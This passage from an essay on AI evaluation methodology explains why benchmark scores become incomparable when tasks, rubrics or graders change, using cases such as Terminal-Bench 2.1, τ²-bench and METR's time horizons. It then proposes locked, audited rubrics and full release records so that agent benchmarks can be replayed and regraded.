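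The result depends entirely on R. If R would have scored 50% on the second benchmark but a faulty scaffold reduced its score to 27%, Q's true lead is 10 points. A single bad score affects the real index less because many models connect its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and a model needs at least four scores to be included.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a value is meaningful only relative to other values. Epoch AI also warns in its *FAQ* that a model's value can shift when new results for other models arrive. It is therefore best to compare values from the same release of the index.

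The method assumes that one number can describe a model's general capability. A model that is excellent in one specialty may get a low value, and a model whose developer optimized it for particular benchmarks may get one that is too high. Epoch AI also uses each model's best score across settings such as reasoning effort. This is reasonable for estimating what a model can do at its best, but it favors models tested in more settings, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

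Epoch AI treats a revised benchmark as a separate one, with its own difficulty and slope. Its index, for example, has separate entries for versions 1 and 2 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. About 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of version 1 had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum when it rescales scores on those tiers. A score of 40% becomes about 70%. This assumes that models earn no credit on the faulty problems. If a model has taken both versions, only its version 2 score counts. No model therefore contributes scores on both versions, so their relative difficulty has to be estimated from models' results on other benchmarks.

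### New rubrics under an old name

Separate entries work only if someone knows that the benchmark changed. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, and its developers adopt stricter rubrics that raise the difficulty to 148 but keep the name. A new model with a capability of 150 should then score 55%, whereas it would have scored 73% under the old rubrics. Anyone who assumes the difficulty is 140 would infer a capability of 142 from that score. In the full index, other benchmarks would dilute this error. A leaderboard for that benchmark alone would rank the new model too low relative to models tested earlier.

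Generated rubrics make it easy to accidentally compare scores that were graded differently. A benchmark might keep the same 500 tasks and the same name but generate new rubrics for each release. If the developers also upgrade the rubric generator, the average score can shift, and readers couldn't tell from the benchmark's name that the grading had changed.

Liu documents a similar case in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Release 1.0.0 substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the fixes but included no warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. When Liu regraded 800 saved conversations under the new criteria, 77 changed between pass and fail. The models' scores moved by between -7 and +2.5 points, and the change in grading alone caused GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to swap places in the ranking.

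The developers handled a later change to the banking tasks more openly. They warned that scores would not be comparable and published the leaderboards from before and after regrading. The new grading code reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Regrading can also introduce errors. For four files of saved telecom conversations, the regrading command did not detect how the conversations had been recorded, and it rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still returned a result without reporting an error.

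### How rankings moved in Terminal-Bench 2.1

Regrading saved work isn't enough to make scores comparable if the tasks have changed. For example, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, released version 2.1 in May 2026 with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some of the 28 had tests that rejected valid solutions, some relied on software or websites that had changed, and some gave agents too little time or memory.

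Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. The best-fitting line between the scores, in percent, was

$$\text{score on 2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{score on 2.0}$$

Linking by common systems fits a line to the scores of agents tested on both versions. The line predicts that an agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 would score about 64.5% on version 2.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained 12.1 points, over 7 more than the line predicts, and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, although the line predicts a gain for them too.

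The repairs helped some agents more than others because 19 of the 28 tasks were hard, and an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when the tests start accepting valid solutions. On one programming task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old version had accepted wrong answers.

Some of the changes in rank may be ordinary variation between runs. If results vary as much as they did on SWE-bench Verified, the score from a single run of 89 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, though averaging repeated runs reduces it. The high correlation is good evidence that the repairs did not change the broad order of the agents, but weaker evidence about the order of agents with similar scores.

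Time limits can also change scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another, but most of that gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long. Version 4.0 of the benchmark gives agents eight hours for every task, so scores may change even for tasks with the same instructions and tests.

With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench also adopted a rule for version numbers. The first number changes when evaluators must rerun the agents, for example after a change to the tasks or time limits. The second changes when regrading saved work is enough, for example after a change to a judge. The third changes when old scores remain valid. Under this rule, the repairs in version 2.1 would have required a new first number, because they changed instructions and resources as well as tests.

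Some benchmarks don't rerun their earlier systems. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, changed its task descriptions, tests, evaluation platform and some agents' settings between versions 1.0 and 1.1. It doesn't compare scores across the two versions.

### When the order holds but the trend changes

Revising a benchmark can change how fast systems appear to improve, even if their ranking stays the same. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks, revised some existing tasks and moved to new evaluation software.

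Models with published estimates for both versions of the test stayed in the same order. But the estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because estimates are now lower for older models and higher for newer ones, the time horizon appears to have grown faster since 2023, doubling every 131 days rather than every 165 days as under the old test.

Part of that difference may come from which models METR included. It re-estimated only 14 of 33, partly because some were no longer available. To calculate the trend since 2019, METR had to combine its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This method assumes that the old estimates would have been similar on the new tasks, but the two GPT-4 estimates, the oldest that METR redid, fell the most.

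## Designing an adaptive evaluation that others can repeat

Evaluators could have avoided many of these broken comparisons by fixing the rubric before grading and saving everything that went into each score. Researchers have tested one method that does much of this, but only for grading text. An agent benchmark needs more steps, because each task has its own rubric and the agents' work varies from run to run.

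### Turning a human rubric into a locked checklist

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-stage method for applying a human-written rubric with a language-model judge.

First, a language model converts the rubric into 20 checklist items, grouped under traits such as organization or accuracy. It is instructed to cover every key concept in the official rubric and not to invent a new scoring system. Each item specifies the evidence the judge must give. For example, a grammar error needs a quoted sentence, while a verdict on tone needs a short diagnosis with supporting passages.

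The software saves the checklist with a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single word, the hash changes. The model might write a different checklist on another run, so the grading is stable only because the same saved checklist is used for every text.

Next, the judge receives a text with numbered sentences and marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A program checks that the judge's quotations appear in the sentences it cites. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that have little to do with the mark. The marks then give a score for each trait. For example, marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on a trait's five items total 6 of 10 points, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

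The last stage corrects for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. Using 200 texts that people have scored, a regression combines the trait scores and other signals into one number, $z$. The software converts that number to the human scale by rank:

$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\bigl(F_Z(z)\bigr)$$

Here $F_Z(z)$ is the share of the 200 texts whose number is no higher than $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same rank. If people gave a 5 or 6 to the top tenth of the texts, a new text whose number falls in the top tenth also gets a 5 or 6.

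### How well RULERS agrees with people

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts written from structured data. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalizes a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

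RULERS agreed best with the human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. The exceptions were the two Llama judges on summaries, where a simpler checklist method did better. The smaller Llama's agreement with the human scores on summaries was only 0.206 with RULERS.

This comparison favors RULERS because the other methods didn't use the 200 human scores, so Hong and colleagues calibrated those methods in the same way, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The last column shows the agreement when the judge interprets the raw rubric for each text instead of using the locked checklist.

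| Texts | Direct scoring | Best calibrated alternative | RULERS | RULERS without the locked checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays using sources | 0.458 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| Texts from structured data | 0.492 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.548 |

Calibration may explain part of RULERS' advantage on essays, because RULERS gives the regression several trait scores to weigh and each alternative gives it only one. But the advantage is too large for calibration to explain all of it. On the other two datasets, RULERS' lead over the best alternative is small enough to be due to chance. With 100 human scores instead of 200, RULERS did worse on summaries than calibrated direct scoring (0.339 against 0.374). It also used about 3.4 times as many tokens per essay as direct scoring on the larger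 essay set.

### How much locking contributes

Without the locked checklist, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07. None of the four drops is much larger than its standard error, but their average of 0.045 is about twice its standard error if the errors are independent. This is modest evidence that the checklist helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of locking, because the judge lost the checklist's structure as well as its fixed wording. A cleaner test would have a model write a new checklist for every text.

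Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, and removing the conversion by rank lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11. Only the largest drop, on the texts from structured data, is clearly more than noise.

Hong and colleagues also paraphrased the rubrics and reversed their order. Agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable with RULERS, but tended to shift more with methods that put the raw rubric in the prompt. But agreement over a whole dataset can stay the same even if the scores of many individual texts change.

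The experiments also don't measure how much grades depend on which checklist the model happens to write. Hong and colleagues had a model convert each rubric three times and found that the original rubric supported almost all the checklist items, but they don't report grading the same texts with all three versions.

### Why agents are harder

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on text scoring, not on agents. Its locked checklist and quotation check would transfer easily to an agent benchmark, but its calibration would not. Their larger essay set has one rubric for thousands of essays, but a benchmark of 500 tasks, each with its own rubric, would need 100,000 human-scored outputs to calibrate every rubric on 200. A single calibration for all tasks would need far fewer, but it would assume that the judge is equally strict on every rubric.

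The conversion by rank also caps scores at the highest one people gave to a calibration example, even for an output that does better than all the examples. If the examples come from today's agents, two much stronger agents released next year could both get that maximum score.

Quotations are also weaker evidence for actions. A line from a patch can show that an agent edited a particular file, but the judge needs the full list of changes to confirm that the agent left all the other files alone. As evidence that the agent ran the tests, the judge should cite the recorded command and its output, not the agent's statement that it ran them.

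### A procedure for an agent benchmark

The following procedure uses locking and also measures how much the choice of rubric matters. Suppose a team has 240 tasks and wants to compare five agents.

The team should first decide whether to estimate performance on one adopted set of rubrics or on all the rubrics its generator could write. It should also record the pass mark, the number of runs and the main comparison before it sees any results.

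The team then generates the rubrics before anyone sees the agents' outputs. Otherwise, the person who writes or edits the rubrics may concentrate on the failures of whichever agent they read first. Because of criteria drift, it also helps to read some outputs early, and the team can set aside 40 tasks for that. The rubrics for those tasks can't be reused on other tasks, but the team can improve the generator's instructions and apply them to the remaining 200.

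NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to tune on separate data and calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. For expensive agent tasks, tuning on 40 of 240 items seems more sensible.

The team next audits the rubrics by grading a known good solution and a known bad one for each task, then reading every rubric under which the good one scores low or the bad one scores high. In Gerek and colleagues' study, this check would have flagged the 47 official fixes that scored below 0.5. Reviewers should look for criteria that add requirements that aren't in the task, describe only one way of solving it, or count the same fault twice, and they should record every edit. The solutions used for the audit shouldn't come from the agents being compared.

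The team can then lock the rubrics, their weights, the judge's prompt and settings, and the scoring formula. It should publish a hash of these before running the agents. If the rubrics are private, outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that nobody changed them after the results came in.

The judge grades all five agents on the same rubrics, with their outputs in shuffled order and a new conversation for each output. The team should grade some outputs twice to measure the judge's noise, and regrade an anchor set if grading takes weeks. It should count missing verdicts separately from failures.

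The team then picks 50 of the 200 tasks at random and, for each one, generates two more rubrics with the same generator and one with a generator built on a different model. These rubrics need the same audit as the locked ones so that the audit doesn't skew the comparison. The two from the same generator show how much scores vary by chance, and the third may reveal a bias shared by the first generator's rubrics. At Gerek and colleagues' prices, the original 200 rubrics and their grading cost $55 in total, and the extra rubrics and their grading add about $41.

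Fifty tasks are enough for a useful estimate of the standard deviation. With three rubrics per task from one generator and roughly normal variation, the estimate is accurate to within about 14%, compared with about 31% for ten tasks.

Finally, the team publishes how much the results vary across rubrics. Suppose one agent's lead over another on a single task has a standard deviation of 0.10 across rubrics. Over 200 tasks, the choice of rubric then contributes a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.007, to the average lead. A lead of 0.01 could easily be due to the choice of rubrics, while a lead of 0.05 almost certainly isn't, unless the rubric generator is biased. The team should also report the lead under the other generator's rubrics and the share of tasks on which the agents changed order.

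Separate error bars for each agent are a poor guide to the uncertainty in the difference between two agents' scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source framework for rubric grading, compared research agents on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the 95% intervals of the top two agents overlapped. But a test that compared them question by question found a significant difference (p = 0.003), because both agents had answered the same questions and the judge had used the same rubrics.

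### The release record

Another team can check the result only if it has the material behind it. The table lists what a complete release contains.

| Part | What to save |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Instructions, starting files, software environment and any frozen scenarios |
| Agent | Model version, provider, prompts, settings, time limits and the exact version of the scaffold |
| Raw outputs | Every attempt with its full record of actions, including crashes, and the files in the form the judge received |
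| Rubrics | Criteria, weights and hash, the generator's model and prompt, and all edits from the audit |
| Judge | Model version, provider, settings and the complete prompt for each output, including any examples |
| Order | The order of grading, which outputs shared a conversation, and the date of each call |
| Verdicts | The judge's full response on every criterion, and every failed or missing call |
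| Calculation | Scoring code, exclusions and the method for averaging |

If the judge learns while grading, the record also needs its saved state at each step.

A random seed can't replace the saved outputs and verdicts. Autorubric stores one master seed for each experiment and uses it to reproduce choices such as the order of the possible answers shown to an LLM judge. Rao and Callison-Burch state that the seed controls only randomness outside the language model. A rerun with the same seed gives the judge the same prompts, but the judge may still return different verdicts.

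### Replaying, regrading and rerunning

"We reproduced the score" can mean three different things.

| What the second team does | How close the results should be | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Replays stored verdicts | Identical | The published score follows from the verdicts and weights |
| Regrades stored outputs | In Gerek and colleagues' tests, a standard deviation of about 0.02 per patch | The judge grades the same work in the same way |
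| Reruns the agents | In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for an average over 500 tasks | The agents perform as well again |

Replaying takes almost no compute and needs no language model. If the result differs at all from the original, there is an error in the calculation or the record is incomplete. Replaying can reveal a wrong weight or an excluded task, but not a wrong verdict. It would also have revealed the ungraded attempts that Liu found on one leaderboard, if the record distinguished a missing verdict from a failure.

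If a rerun gives a different score, regrading the old outputs helps show whether the agents or the judge caused the change. A team can also regrade with newly generated rubrics to test whether the result depends on the original ones.

*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) is a benchmark that others can replay from the raw data onward. A program turns sensor logs from buildings into 532 conversations in which an agent must look up and interpret measurements. In one task, the user requests an air pressure reading without saying when it was taken, so the agent has to ask for the time. The user then requests the reading nearest to 07:03, and the correct answer is the one taken about 24 seconds after that.

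Kim and Lee distinguish three kinds of replay. Selection replay starts from the frozen sensor data and selects the same 532 tasks in the same order. Artifact replay recalculates the correct answers and the evidence for each task, and it reproduced the released files byte for byte. Trajectory rescoring applies the saved scoring program to the agents' recorded conversations without running the agents again.

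The saved conversations also show failures that the final answers don't. Of 216 failed attempts, 123 had passed the check on the final answer. In 202 of the 216, the full record showed at least one failed requirement that this check had missed, such as a query to the wrong sensor.

Kim and Lee's replays are exact because ordinary programs write the tasks and grade the results. If a language model writes the rubrics, the evaluator has to save the rubrics themselves. Even in BTS-AgentBench, replay doesn't regenerate the agents' responses, so it confirms that a recorded attempt deserved its score but not that the agent would succeed again.

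### Objections to locked rubrics

Locking a rubric preserves its mistakes. If a criterion requires a particular function name that the task never mentions, every later agent loses the same points, and the hash shows only that the rubric hasn't changed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that RULERS can't repair a vague or incomplete source rubric.

Evaluators who find a flaw in the rubric should correct it openly, give it a new version number and regrade every saved output. At half a cent per judgment, regrading 15 agents on 500 tasks costs $37.50. Developers may still report mostly the criteria that hurt their own agents, so reviewers should decide on a correction without knowing whose score it would raise, and then publish its effect on every agent.

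The version number should show whether old scores remain valid. NAAIMES suggests changing the last number for bug fixes, but a fix to a grader can move scores by tens of points. Terminal-Bench's rule is better because it bases the number on what evaluators have to redo. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, has an even stricter rule, under which any change to the tasks or the programs that check them creates a new version.

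A second objection is that developers can optimize their agents for criteria that never change. This is a serious problem for generated rubrics, since Skalnes and colleagues found that answers edited to satisfy every generated criterion still failed most of the expert criteria they had failed before editing. Hong and colleagues warn that a standardized grader may be easier to game, and recommend regular rubric reviews and human spot checks.

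Keeping some tasks and their rubrics private makes it harder for developers to train models for the evaluation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding part of a benchmark, but warns that this substantially reduces the risk only if the private share is large, because developers can generate similar training data from whatever is public. Outsiders can't check the private results themselves, but an independent body with access to the full record could do it for them.

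Evaluators can also check for tuning to the published rubrics by generating new rubrics for public tasks. If an agent leads by 0.08 on the published rubrics but by 0.02 on unseen ones from the same generator, its developer may have tuned it to the published criteria. Some decline is normal for the top-ranked agent because a top score is partly luck, so the evaluator should compare its decline with those of other leading agents. This check doesn't detect tuning to patterns that recur across the generator's rubrics, because the new rubrics would contain them too.

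The third objection is that a locked rubric still needs a judge, and the provider can retire a hosted model at any time. Other teams can then replay the stored verdicts but can't regrade anything with the original judge. The evaluator should therefore grade all outputs with a second judge from the start, preferably an open-weight model, which the evaluator can store. An open-weight judge isn't necessarily worse. On the larger essay set, RULERS reached 0.718 with the larger Llama and 0.712 with GPT-4o.

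However, the second judge's results may support a different conclusion. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, Gemini's research agent led OpenAI's by 0.072 with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 0.039 with Gemini 3 Flash, and only the first lead was statistically significant. Switching judges also raised the three agents' scores by different amounts, from 0.04 to 0.15, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the two judges' scores interchangeable. The evaluator should publish each judge's results separately, so that one complete set remains usable if the other judge becomes unavailable.

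These replies make locking a good default for comparing agents, as long as the team has the resources to keep and regrade the outputs. It is less suitable for early exploration, when a team is still discovering what can go wrong.

### What current guidance requires

Most guidance on these steps is voluntary. NAAIMES's July 2026 guide formally excludes agent evaluations, although NAAIMES notes that many of the guide's practices apply to them. Canada's guidance covers evaluation reports in general. The table compares both with the procedure above.

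| Step | NAAIMES | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| State what the evaluation measures | Recommended | Recommended |
| Write rubrics before seeing outputs | Not required; evaluators may refine rubrics on early outputs if they document each change | Not covered |
| Check the judge against people | Recommended, on a representative sample | Disclose how far people checked the grading |
| Use the same rubrics for all systems | Recommended in every case | Not covered |
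| Grade with additional rubrics | Optional | Not covered |
| Report uncertainty | Recommended | Recommended for almost all evaluations |
| Record the judge's prompt and version | Recommended | Recommended, with disclosure |
| Save raw outputs and verdicts | Recommended | Not covered |

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency that covers both models and agents and was open for comment until March 31, 2026. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to define their objectives, document their settings, track results and qualify their claims. It also suggests reporting results for individual items and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

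Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should require repeat runs instead of making them optional. The researchers ran agents five times on each task and found that two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail the same tasks each time. They also found that removing tasks with known grading errors improved nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures, which supports auditing a benchmark before using it.

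*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires anyone submitting an evaluation to the UK AI Security Institute's suite for autonomous systems to use Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. A common framework makes it easier to log and rerun an evaluation, but it doesn't ensure that two agents are graded with the same rubric. The institute has also published a statistical framework for assessing language-model judges and an early case study on analyzing agents' transcripts.

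The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose whether to sign, comes closest to a general rule on reproducibility. According to NAAIMES, its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity.

An evaluator could follow NAAIMES's and Canada's recommendations and still publish error bars that don't account for the choice of rubric. In Canada's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which accounts for the choice of questions. If a language model also wrote the grading criteria, the evaluator needs scores from additional rubrics to find out how much wider the interval should be.
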